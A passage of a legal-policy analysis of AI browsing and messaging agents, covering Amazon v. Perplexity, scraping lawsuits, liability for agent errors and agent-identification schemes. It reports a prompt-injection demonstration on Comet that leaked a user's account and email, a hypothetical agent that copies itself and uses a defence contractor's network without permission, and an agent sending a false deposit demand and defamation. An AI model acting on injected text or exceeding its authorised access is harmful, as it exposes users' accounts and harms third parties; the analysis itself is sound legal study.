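*Power Ventures* was still a good precedent for Amazon. Power and Perplexity both had users' permission, received a letter withdrawing the platform's permission, and got around a technical block. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon quoted the *Power Ventures* court's warning that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse after permission has ended. The panel distinguished the case because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. It also pointed out that the earlier court had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook.

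The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a federal trial court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user. The panel acknowledged that the Assistant does more, because it clicks and types. Comet falls between the two cases. The panel treated the route of the requests as decisive, but a court that cared more about who makes the decisions could reasonably have put Comet closer to Power.

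Amazon also made the practical argument that a website's owner is well placed to guard against an agent that goes wrong, but only if it can recognise the agent and refuse it. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* recounts a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser company, of how an agent can go wrong. After a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page that contained a prompt injection, the attacker ended up with the user's Perplexity account and email from their Gmail.

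Educated Guesswork nevertheless doubts that this explains the lawsuit. Ordinary browsers have security flaws too, and thieves have easier ways to defraud Amazon's customers, such as using stolen card numbers. Amazon also earns money from sponsored products, which an agent can ignore. The false name has an innocent precedent as well. Browsers have long copied parts of each other's user-agent strings because websites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. That explains why a new browser would resemble Chrome, but Perplexity could have kept the Chrome string and added a word to show that the Assistant was active. Amazon was asking for that disclosure, and Perplexity declined because Amazon would have used it to block the Assistant.

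Several civil-liberties groups filed briefs supporting Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and its partners argued that the CFAA applies only to those who access a computer, and that Comet's users, not Perplexity, do so. The court adopted this view and, as EFF later noted, said that the brief by McSherry and colleagues described the system "most clearly".

ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, raised the concern that if a letter from a platform is enough to turn a visit into hacking, a company could use one to stop journalism or research it dislikes. A researcher might, for example, use automated accounts to test whether a job site shows different adverts to men and women. The August ruling does little to relieve this serious concern. A researcher who runs the software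 on a university computer is plainly the person accessing the site, so the outcome would still depend on authorisation. *hiQ* helps researchers who use public pages, but those who go behind a login still risk liability under *Power Ventures*.

### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and a trial could produce different facts. The decision binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit's states, and the judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open claims in contract and tort, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

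A court elsewhere might also hold that a party who directs, induces or controls someone else's violation may be liable, a theory that got little attention here. The judge in Ryanair's case accepted it and rejected Booking's argument that only the party performing the unauthorised access can be liable, as described in IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. The theory still requires someone to have committed a violation, so if Amazon's customers are authorised to use their own accounts, Perplexity has not induced them to break the CFAA.

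On September 21, 2026, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the judges. Amazon has not yet proved this. If it does, and if the statement concerned which machines contact Amazon, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

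The day before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says whatever users share goes into secure storage, where Muse can use it without seeing it. Under the CFAA, whose computer uses a password to log in would matter more than whether Muse can see the password.

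### The test applied to four designs

Under the August ruling, CFAA liability seems to depend on whose machine contacts the platform and who is directing the agent at the time. If the user's machine makes contact under the user's direction, the company behind the agent is fairly safe. If the company's machine makes contact, *Power Ventures* makes it relevant whether the platform refused permission and whether the company continued anyway. The Ninth Circuit has ruled only on Comet, so the other three rows below are based on analogy and are not settled law.

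| Design | Whose machine contacts the platform | Who probably has access | What would help the platform's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet on the user's computer | The user's | The user | Proof that Perplexity's servers make contact, or that the Assistant acts with little direction |
| Browser in an agent company's cloud | The company's, or one it rents | The company, perhaps together with the user | A letter or block that the company ignores, and pages behind a login |
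| Linked device on the operator's own computer | The operator's | The operator | A ban that the operator evades, or an account owner who never agreed |
| Linked device on a company's servers | The company's | The company, perhaps together with the account's owner | A letter or block that the company ignores |

**A browser in the cloud.** Suppose the user asks for the same printer ink, but the browser runs on the agent company's server, which holds the Amazon cookie. The company can no longer rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most, which was that the user's own computer sent the requests. If Amazon has told the company to stop, the case looks much like *Power Ventures*.

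The company could still argue that it only rents out a computer and that the customer uses it. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the Perplexity ruling with the *Cablevision* case. Cablevision stored television recordings on its own equipment, but the court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, and the argument would suit a company that rents out empty browsers better than one whose own model decides what to click. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster prevailed over RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy tickets quickly. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG routed their purchase requests through its own IP addresses. A company may therefore become legally responsible if it does more to help its customers, though no court has said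 how much help is enough.

The cloud company faces less legal risk if its agent reads only public pages. Under *hiQ*, it has a good argument that these pages have no access barrier, regardless of which machine sends the request.

Someone who runs OpenClaw on their own computer and links it to their own WhatsApp account accesses WhatsApp in the plainest sense, because their machine contacts WhatsApp and they set the agent to work. The model vendor's role resembles that of Perplexity's servers, since it receives and returns text without contacting WhatsApp. The developers of OpenClaw and Baileys are even less directly involved, because they only publish code that others run.

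The operator would probably not be liable. WhatsApp's terms forbid automatic messaging, but breaking them is not enough for liability under *Power Ventures*. The operator is also entitled to read the chats in their own account, so it is hard to argue under *Van Buren* that they accessed anything off limits. WhatsApp could reply that it authorises people to connect only with approved clients, and could cite *NSO*. That comparison is weak as long as the agent only reads and writes the owner's messages, and the rule of lenity would count against extending the law to cover such an agent.

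WhatsApp would have a better case if it banned the owner and the owner opened another account to keep the agent running, because the owner would then know that WhatsApp had refused permission. The answer also changes if the operator tricked somebody else into linking the device. An attacker who reads chats that way, as the lotusbail package allowed, has no permission from either that person or WhatsApp.

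**A linked device at a hosting company.** Suppose the dental clinic's receptionist scans a code from a company that runs the agent on its own servers. The company's server holds the linked device's keys, receives the messages and sends the replies. The receptionist has agreed to the link and WhatsApp may not know about the company, so the company can at first argue that it has permission. Power Ventures was in much the same position before Facebook sent its cease-and-desist letter.

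If WhatsApp then writes to the company and blocks its connections, and the company moves to new addresses, its case closely resembles Power's. Both act with the users' consent, send messages to the users' contacts and continue after the platform has refused. This is probably the riskiest of the four designs for the company that offers it, although WhatsApp would still have to prove $5,000 of loss under the CFAA.

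Even a successful claim by WhatsApp would not help a patient who paid the false $200 deposit, because WhatsApp would be suing over access to its servers, while the patient's complaint is about what the message said.

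## Contract, copyright and who answers for the harm

The August 2026 ruling on Perplexity's Comet browser dealt only with anti-hacking law. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), a law firm's review of the decision, notes that a platform may still sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement, circumvention of technical protections, or torts (civil wrongs outside contract). These claims protect the platform. Someone an agent has cheated or defamed needs a separate claim and must first identify someone to sue.

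### Whom the terms bind

A platform that sues for breach of its terms must show that a contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the other party broke the contract, and that the breach caused damage. In disputes over automated access, the parties mostly argue about whether there was a contract and whether there was damage.

Someone who clicks "I agree" when opening an account makes a *click-wrap* contract. Many websites claim that people accept their terms just by visiting, an arrangement lawyers call *browse-wrap*. In the Ninth Circuit, browse-wrap terms bind visitors who actually know about them. They bind others only if the site displays the terms conspicuously and the visitor does something that clearly signals agreement.

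Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied this test in *Order Dismissing Complaint* (2024). X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that scrapes websites and sells scraping tools. Bright Data had opened an X account by February 2016 but said it had since closed it. Alsup thought closing the account made no difference, because Bright Data knew what X's terms said and kept scraping.

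By the same test, an Amazon customer who shops through Comet has accepted Amazon's terms. A company that has received a letter quoting a site's terms can't claim it didn't know about them. But someone whose agent reads one public page may never have heard of the terms and probably has no contract with the site.

Even a company with an account may be free to scrape while logged out. In January 2024, another California federal judge ruled for Bright Data without a trial on Meta's contract claim. Proskauer, which represented Bright Data, mentions the result in *California Court Issues Another Noteworthy Decision Dismissing Breach of Contract* (2024). The judge read the Facebook and Instagram terms as governing what people do as users, so the terms did not bar logged-out visitors from collecting public data. X's terms prohibited scraping "in any form, for any purpose". A platform can therefore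 close much of this gap by rewriting its terms. The gap is of little use to an agent on a linked device or in a shopping account, since such an agent is always logged in.

hiQ, the company that scraped LinkedIn profiles, lost on contract after its success under the CFAA. According to ZwillGen, it had expressly agreed to LinkedIn's user agreement. The trial court found in late 2022 that hiQ broke the agreement by scraping and by hiring crowd workers to create fake profiles. But the court mostly refused to decide the case without a trial, as Neuburger (2022), in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping*, explained, and hiQ could still argue that it would be unfair to enforce the agreement.

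The companies then settled. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) reports a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. The parties agreed to that judgment, so it has no value as precedent. The case supports platforms on what counts as a breach, but it offers little guidance on how much they could recover in damages.

A breach of contract that causes no damage usually isn't worth suing over. X couldn't identify any loss from automated access itself, so Judge Alsup dismissed that part of its contract claim. WhatsApp would have the same trouble suing a user whose agent sent a few texts, and it can suspend the account without going to court.

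A platform may have a stronger case against the company that sells the tool. It can sue for *tortious interference* if the seller knew about the platform's contract with its users, deliberately induced them to break it, and so caused damage. Alsup accepted that X had plausibly alleged inducement, because Bright Data sold a "Scraping Browser" that it marketed for use on X. This part of the claim also failed only for lack of damage. The theory would fit a company that advertises its agent for use on a shopping site that bans agents. It fits OpenClaw less well, because OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent that people can use in many ways without breaking anyone's terms.

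### When copyright law displaces the terms

X also wanted to stop Bright Data from copying and selling posts. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup held that federal copyright law *preempts*, or overrides, X's state-law claims over the copying.

Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of preemption. *Express preemption* comes from a section of the Copyright Act that cancels state-law rights equivalent to copyright. *Conflict preemption* cancels state law that undermines Congress's goals. Most courts had considered only express preemption in scraping cases, but Alsup relied on conflict preemption. Copyright gives authors control over some kinds of copying and leaves other kinds free to everyone. If X could use its terms to forbid all copying and charge for exceptions, it would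 be running a private copyright system over material that belongs to its users.

Another judge in the same district reached a different result in March 2026, in Reddit's suit against Anthropic for allegedly scraping posts to train Claude. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson found no preemption and sent the case back to state court, because each of Reddit's claims involved an "extra element" beyond copying, such as breaking a promise in the user agreement. The "extra element" test applies to express preemption, so the two judges were partly answering different questions. Neither ruling binds other judges, and a platform's chances may depend on which question its judge considers.

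Alsup's argument is stronger for bulk copying of public posts than for most of what personal agents do. WhatsApp's ban on automated messaging, for example, restricts how people use its service, which copyright doesn't cover. An operator who breaks the ban could hardly use copyright law as a defence.

### The rule against breaking digital locks

Copyright law can also help a platform. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it illegal to circumvent a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately prohibits supplying tools for doing so. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act.

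Google sued SerpApi under this law in December 2025. SerpApi, a company with about 42 employees, sells Google's search results to customers including Perplexity. Google protects the results with SearchGuard, a system of browser tests and CAPTCHAs that it launched in January 2025. According to Google's complaint, SerpApi solved a test once and shared the resulting pass with machines around the world. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports SerpApi's estimate that the minimum penalty would total $7.06 trillion, which implies about 35 billion violations. The penalties were designed for people who copy DVDs, and they can add up to absurd sums when a machine commits the violations.

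In July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi. She ruled out any further claim over results without copyrighted content. However, she let Google try again over Knowledge Panels, the information boxes beside the results, which can contain images that Google licenses from others (PPC Land, *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, 2026). Google filed a new complaint on August 10, and she dismissed it on November 9. Google had until November 30 to amend it again or lose the case for good (Schwartz, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, 2026). The judge has not ruled that SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

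Reddit has had more success under the same law in a case that also involves SearchGuard. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in New York, accuses SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity of taking Reddit posts from Google's results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court let the main circumvention claims against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed.

| Question | Google's suit in California | Reddit's suit in New York |
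|---|---|---|
| Does SearchGuard protect copyrighted work? | Not for ordinary results | Plausibly, because some excerpts from posts are long and creative enough |
| Did the copyright owners authorise it? | Google has not shown this, even with its Reddit licence | Plausibly, through Reddit's user agreement and its deal with Google |
| Do disguised browsers and solved CAPTCHAs count as circumvention? | Yes, if Google's allegations are true | Yes, if Reddit's allegations are true |

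The courts disagree most directly about authorisation, because both considered Reddit's arrangement with Google. Both ruled only on the companies' allegations, so later evidence could change either result.

Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts, and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. The New York court reasoned that the DMCA lets "any person injured" sue, and that Reddit also owns tens of thousands of posts and comments it wrote itself. This answers the objection about who may sue, but not Masnick's broader worry that companies are charging for access to the open web and that ordinary users will lose access too.

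The court's reasoning partly supports that worry. SearchGuard lets people read the results and keeps machines out, and the court compared it to a front door that recognises residents' faces. If that is right, any CAPTCHA in front of a copyrighted article could count as a lock. A personal agent that solves one to read the article for its owner might then break federal law, even though the owner could have read the same page without an agent. Neither case involved such an agent, and a court might hesitate to go that far.

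Perplexity's legal position also depends on whose machine sends the requests. In Reddit's case, the court found it plausible that Perplexity itself got around SearchGuard, because it allegedly ran the searches. With Comet, the user's browser contacted Amazon, and the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the visitor.

### Damage to servers, and the supplier of the software

To prove trespass to chattels in California, a platform must show that the visitor impaired its servers or kept it from using them for a substantial time. The platform can't count the money it spent keeping the visitor out as harm, although it can under the CFAA.

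X added a trespass claim to its suit against Bright Data in November 2023, but it asserted only that Bright Data had reduced X's server capacity, which Alsup found insufficient. He noted that a scraper may burden a server less than a browser does, because it can request one item where a browser loads dozens. X then alleged that scrapers move through the site in unusual patterns and cause occasional server failures, and that only millions of dollars' worth of extra capacity had prevented a collapse. MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules* reports that Alsup accepted these allegations as sufficient. One person's shopping assistant almost certainly wouldn't do this kind of damage, though a large scraping company might.

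Platforms that can't show damage to their servers have sometimes brought other claims against the software's supplier. The usual example is *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, in which the court granted a preliminary injunction against RMG, a supplier of ticket-buying software. The injunction rested on copyright, circumvention and Ticketmaster's terms, although RMG's customers, the ticket brokers, may have been running the software. In comments published with McCarthy's post on the Comet ruling, Goldman asks whether Ticketmaster should now have to sue the brokers instead, or whether its win means Amazon should beat Perplexity on other grounds.

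Amazon has a better chance on those grounds than it had under the CFAA. RMG built its product to get past one company's defences. Perplexity also updated Comet to get past Amazon's block, but Comet is a general browser with many other uses.

### Two false messages and five possible defendants

Suppose the dental clinic's receptionist pays a hosting company to run OpenClaw, linked to the receptionist's personal WhatsApp account. The agent misreads some notes and tells a patient that a $200 deposit is due and that Dr. Lee, who recently left the clinic, was dismissed for theft. Both claims are false. The patient pays the deposit and repeats the story about Lee to others.

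The patient might sue for fraud, which requires proof that the defendant made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, intended the patient to rely on it, and caused a loss as a result. Lee might sue for defamation, which requires a false statement of fact about Lee, communicated to someone else, and usually at least negligence by the defendant. Either could also claim negligence by proving that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. The rules vary between US states, and the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for agents, so how courts would apply them here is partly a guess.

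| Defendant | What the patient or Lee would have to prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist (the user and operator) | Carelessness in letting the agent write to patients unchecked; for fraud, knowledge that the message was false, or recklessness | Knew nothing about the messages |
| Author of the open-source tool | A duty to strangers, and a flaw that a careful developer would have fixed | Published free code with warnings and had no control over its use |
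| Hosting company | That it helped to shape the messages, or knew the agent was misbehaving and let it continue | Only ran software that the customer chose |
| Model vendor | That it could foresee this kind of harm and failed to take reasonable precautions | Could not know who would receive the text |
| WhatsApp | That it helped to create the messages | Only carried them, and could not read them |

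The receptionist, as the agent's user, is the most promising defendant. A fraud claim will probably fail, because the receptionist was asleep and did not know about the lie. Negligence is more plausible, especially as OpenClaw recommends that users approve drafts before the agent sends them. If the $200 went to the clinic, the patient may not need to prove fault to get it back, since people can usually recover money they paid by mistake from whoever received it.

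The clinic may have to answer for the receptionist too. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but not for independent conduct that was never meant to serve the employer. A message about a deposit was meant to serve the clinic, even if it came from a personal account. The clinic would gain little by blaming the AI. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

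The developer of OpenClaw is much further from the harm. Open-source licences normally disclaim all liability, but that disclaimer binds only people who accepted the licence, and neither the patient nor Lee did. The larger obstacle to a claim is showing that someone who publishes free code owes a duty to everyone its users might message. The claim would be stronger if the developer had known about a specific flaw and not fixed it, but a model's misreading of a note isn't obviously a flaw in the harness. Product liability, which can apply without negligence, generally covers injuries and damaged property, so it wouldn't cover a $200 loss.

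The hosting company's server holds the linked device's keys, so the company can disconnect the agent at any time. If it ignored a complaint, that would be strong evidence of negligence. It might rely on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information someone else provides. But the protection does not cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A company that only rents out a computer should qualify, while one that writes the agent's instructions and chooses its model might not.

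The same law may not protect the model vendor, because its model wrote the words. The claimant would still have to prove negligence. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in one such case, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because the journalist did not believe the claim and OpenAI had warned users about errors. In Lee's case, the patient had no warning and thought a person at the clinic was writing, but it was the receptionist, not the vendor, who used the model this way.

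**The platform.** WhatsApp could suspend the account within seconds of a report, yet it is the least likely of the five to pay damages. Section 230 protects it even if it knew about earlier complaints, unless it helped to create the messages. A good argument for this rule is that a messaging service liable for every lie would need to read everyone's messages. But the rule also gives the company best placed to stop the account little legal reason to act quickly.

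### Linking the agent's act to a person

The patient and Lee can use these claims only if they know whom to sue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this the problem of *thin identity*, the task of tying every AI action to a human principal, the person on whose behalf the AI acts. In their example, a user lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and one of the agents involved uses a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

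Arbel and colleagues argue that a court can't assess negligence in such a case until somebody has identified the agent and the person who sent it, because the court needs to know what that person asked for and what precautions they took. The same applies to the clinic. The patient sees only a phone number, and if the receptionist denies running an agent, the hosting company's records may be the only proof. Even people who mean no harm have a reason to keep their link to an agent obscure, because they risk liability whenever it makes a mistake.

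Identifying the principal doesn't guarantee a remedy, because that person may be abroad or unable to pay, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. Arbel and colleagues therefore also want *thick identity*, which would distinguish one AI agent from another so that the law could penalise the agent itself. They propose an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to the owners, and the company would pay damages from its own assets.

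An A-corp might work for agents that sign contracts or hold money, because other parties could insist on seeing the certificate. It would help the clinic's patient less, because WhatsApp delivers messages without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. When an agent has no assets and takes its instructions from one person, as the receptionist's does, finding that person is more useful than setting up an A-corp.

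### China's debate over dual consent

Chinese lawyers and technologists are debating whose permission an agent needs, a question that comes before liability. Sacks describes two positions that emerged after the first Doubao phone. The first is that the user's consent is enough, because the data belongs to the device's owner, who has told the agent to use it. The second is that the agent also needs authorisation from each app, under criteria the companies negotiate.

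The second view has a precedent in Chinese law. In a 2016 dispute between the social network Sina Weibo and the networking app Maimai, a Beijing court held that an outside company collecting user data through Weibo's official interface needed permission from both Weibo and the users. An agent that taps through an app's screen doesn't use that interface, so the rule may not apply to it.

User consent also has weaknesses. The data-law scholar Wang Yuan argues that an agent's purposes change as it works, so nobody can specify them all when the user agrees. Wang suggests asking for consent again as the task develops, but concedes that people stop reading constant pop-ups. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University instead proposes that the agent hand control back to the user for risky steps such as payments.

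Requiring the app developer's consent as well would help with accountability in one respect, because a developer that had approved an agent would know which company to contact when something went wrong, unlike a bank that sees only taps on a screen. But it would also let developers refuse an agent just because its maker is a competitor. ByteDance's current system is a compromise that favours the agent, since Doubao is gradually starting to operate any app whose developer has not refused.

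US law draws a similar distinction. For Comet, the user's permission was enough because the user's own browser contacted Amazon, but in *Power Ventures* the company also needed Facebook's permission. Neither country's approach requires permission from the people on the other end of a conversation. If the receptionist and WhatsApp had both approved the clinic's agent, Lee would still have had no say in what the agent told the patient.

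## Identifying agents and giving them official access

The clinic's patient can sue only after finding out who ran the agent. Several proposals would make that person easier to find by having agents identify themselves to the platforms they use. But an agent's maker has little reason to identify it if the platform will then block it, so these proposals depend heavily on what access platforms give to identified agents.

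### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a website check who sent a request without relying on the user-agent string. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google are drafting it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The agent's maker signs requests with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

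Suppose a company runs a shopping agent on its own servers, and the agent asks a shop for its page of printer cartridges. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a process that would go as follows:

1. The company publishes its public key in a directory, a file at a fixed address on its website.
2. The agent's software lists the facts it will sign. These include the shop's domain, the company's web address, a fingerprint of the key, and the times when the signature starts and expires.
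3. The software signs the list with the private key and sends the signature with the request.
4. The shop reads the company's address in the request, fetches the directory and finds the key with the right fingerprint. It can keep a copy for later visits.
5. The shop rebuilds the list from the request it received and checks the signature against it.
6. The shop applies its own policy, which might be to serve the page, limit the agent's pace or refuse.

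The agent signs the list *m* and sends the signature *s* = Sign(*private key*, *m*). The shop rebuilds the list as *m′* and computes Verify(*public key*, *m′*, *s*). The check succeeds only if *m′* equals *m* and the two keys form a pair. A signature for one shop fails at another because *m′* contains a different domain.

The shop must also record which website each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key on its own site, wait for the shop to store it, and then use it to sign a request that gives the company's address.

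A signature that covers only the domain works for any page or action on that site until it expires, so someone who gets hold of one request could reuse its signature. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours and advise signing the page's path as well. A stolen private key is harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to revoke it. The company can remove the key from its directory, but shops may keep accepting it until they refresh their stored copies.

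### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published by the company signed the request. It doesn't show which customer instructed the agent, whether the customer allowed this step, or whether the agent behaves well. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people, because websites could use the keys to track them.

After a bad order, the shop would therefore know which company to contact, and the company would have to look up the customer. This is a clear improvement on a rented browser that presents itself as Chrome. The protocol won't stop a dishonest company, which can abandon one web address and start again at another. Meunier and Major say it is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

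If an agent uses a browser rented from another company, the agent and the browser can both sign the request. The browser's signature shows that it passed on a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent's owner authorised the browser to act. The draft leaves such delegation to a separate specification.

The protocol suits agents in the cloud better than agents on users' computers. If Perplexity put a private key in every copy of Comet, any customer could extract it. Perplexity could have its servers sign each request instead, but Amazon could then recognise the Assistant and block it. The protocol also covers only web requests, so it would not apply to OpenClaw's connection to WhatsApp. WhatsApp lacks a reliable label for the program that uses a linked device.

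### Adoption, and the cost of giving an honest name

The network companies that protect websites have been quick to support signatures. Fingerprint, which sells visitor identification, lists Cloudflare, AWS and Akamai as supporters in its guide *Web Bot Auth*, and names OpenAI, Browserbase and Manus among the companies that sign their requests. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer from May 2026, adds that Google was experimenting with signatures. It also gives April 30, 2026 as the due date for the finished specifications, but the protocol was still a draft in September. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a "signed agents" category in August 2025 for agents that act for many end users rather than for one company. These lists of participants don't show how much agent traffic carries a signature.

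Few agents identified themselves in a checkable way at the end of 2025, and one reason may be that websites refuse declared AI agents more often than unfamiliar bots. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites, changing only the user-agent string, and counted only sites that served an ordinary Chrome browser. When the request named OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, 21 per cent of these sites refused it and another 5 per cent sent a different page. Refusal rates for the AI names they tried ranged from 18 to 28 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for a bot with an unfamiliar name and 0.5 per cent for Firefox.

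Proof of identity greatly reduced refusals. The team used Anthropic's real fetcher, which connects from addresses that Anthropic publishes, to request pages that websites had refused to the team's imitation of it. The real fetcher received 77 per cent of them. If the same share held for ChatGPT-User, its refusal rate would fall from 21 per cent to about 5 per cent. The websites could check Anthropic's address but not a signature, so the benefit of signing is still an inference. The inference is reasonable because Chen and colleagues trace most refusals to a few intermediaries, and several big network companies already check signatures.

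Even at a refusal rate of 5 per cent, an agent that proves its identity would be refused more often than one posing as Chrome. Its maker also can't easily find out in advance which sites will refuse it, since 88 per cent of the refusals to AI fetchers did not appear in the site's robots.txt file.

### Should a platform have to admit a user's agent?

A website doesn't have to admit an agent just because the agent can prove who sent it. Pattison and colleagues argue that people should ordinarily be able to use a service through an agent. They would also require agents to identify themselves and the people who authorised them, and platforms to disclose which agents they restrict and why. If a person could use the service anonymously, the agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it.

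Platforms could still restrict agents, but only if the restriction helps prevent a concrete harm, is the mildest measure that works, and does more good than damage. For example, a shop with overloaded servers could limit each agent to ten pages a minute, but it couldn't ban all outside agents to protect its own agents. Lost advertising revenue would probably not justify a ban either, because people may already use ad blockers.

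One objection is that platforms own their servers and shouldn't have to help their rivals. The US Supreme Court took roughly this view of competition law in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Pattison and colleagues reply that they want new law, and that platforms already have to live with screen readers and ad blockers. The comparison works for an agent that reads one page for one person, but it is weaker for an agent that creates far more traffic than its user would. Some platforms told the team that a single question can produce twenty times as much. The proposal allows limits based on cost, so much would depend on who decides whether a limit is justified.

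The claim that agents take nothing from the platform is also doubtful. Pattison and colleagues accept that a platform may stop a subscriber from lending an account to a friend, who might otherwise have paid for one. They argue that an agent is different because it would never have been a customer. But the company behind the agent may profit from commissions or the data it receives. Under the proposal, an agent that collects training data while shopping would exceed its user's authority and lose its protection, but the shop would have no way to check whether the agent was collecting data for training.

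Agents could also overwhelm services that depend on volunteers. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and writing Wikipedia articles. Reviewers noticed, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles. This agent was easy to deal with because it was honest, but hundreds of such agents might exhaust the reviewers even if they were all honest.

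The proposal has no legal force. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat secret blocking as deception when a platform advertises full access, and that Congress could require common standards for identification. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a related bill, the AI AGENT Act, on June 29, 2026.

### A Chinese design that splits the operator's identity

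If agents have to name the people who authorised them, many platforms will collect those names. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that withholds the name from every platform. Its builders scheduled a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. For an individual, it works like this:

1. The person proves their identity once, with a facial check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a reference number, without the name, to the State Information Center (SIC), another government body.
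2. The person registers each agent's public key with SIC, which issues a credential confirming that a verified person is behind the agent.
3. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service checks the proof and keeps it, but doesn't learn the name.
4. If the agent does harm, a legal authority can compel SIC to hand over the reference number, and then compel the ministry to match the number to a name.

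Someone who broke into only one of the two databases could not link names to agents, because the ministry would store the names and SIC would store the agents. Platforms would not have the names, so they could not leak or sell them.

This protects people from companies and thieves, but not from the state. Both agencies belong to the Chinese government, which can lawfully compel them, and no technical control blocks an improper request. Each agency may log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace. Nobody notifies the person traced. A cryptographic scheme could instead require several independent key holders to cooperate before anyone learned a name. He and colleagues accept that this would resist abuse better, though they expect the state would appoint the key holders too. They don't judge whether Chinese courts restrain the tracing power enough.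 Since some of them work for the institutions that run the system, outsiders would need to answer that question anyway.

The design also has drawbacks for victims and platforms. If the clinic's agent carried such a credential, the patient could learn the operator's name only by persuading an authority to start a trace, which may be unrealistic for $200. The trace might lead to someone the real operator had paid to pass the facial check, and that person could register any number of agents afterwards. A platform that blocks one agent can't tell whether its owner has returned with another, although SIC can, because all of a person's agents share one reference number. SIC can also cut off all of that person's agents if an authorised government agency asks.

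Registration is voluntary, though a service can refuse agents that lack a credential. A fraudster would prefer services that don't require one, such as WhatsApp.

### Open banking as a precedent

European banks had a similar dispute with budgeting apps before AI agents existed. The apps asked customers for their bank passwords, logged in as the customer and copied balances from the page. Each visit looked to the bank like the customer's own.

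The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, gave third-party companies a right to access customers' bank accounts with the customer's consent, even without a contract with the bank. These companies need approval from a financial regulator and must identify themselves to the bank each time they connect. Since September 2019, detailed rules have required them to do this with digital certificates. A bank can offer a dedicated interface or let these companies use the customer's own login pages, so software may still work through pages built for people if the company using it identifies itself.

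The directive also requires a bank to refund a customer who denies authorising a payment that a provider started, normally by the end of the next business day. The bank can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was at fault. Providers that start payments must carry insurance or a similar guarantee. A bank may refuse a provider access for documented reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access, and must report the refusal to the regulator. Pattison and colleagues want a similar limit on refusals, but they don't name a regulator to enforce it case by case.

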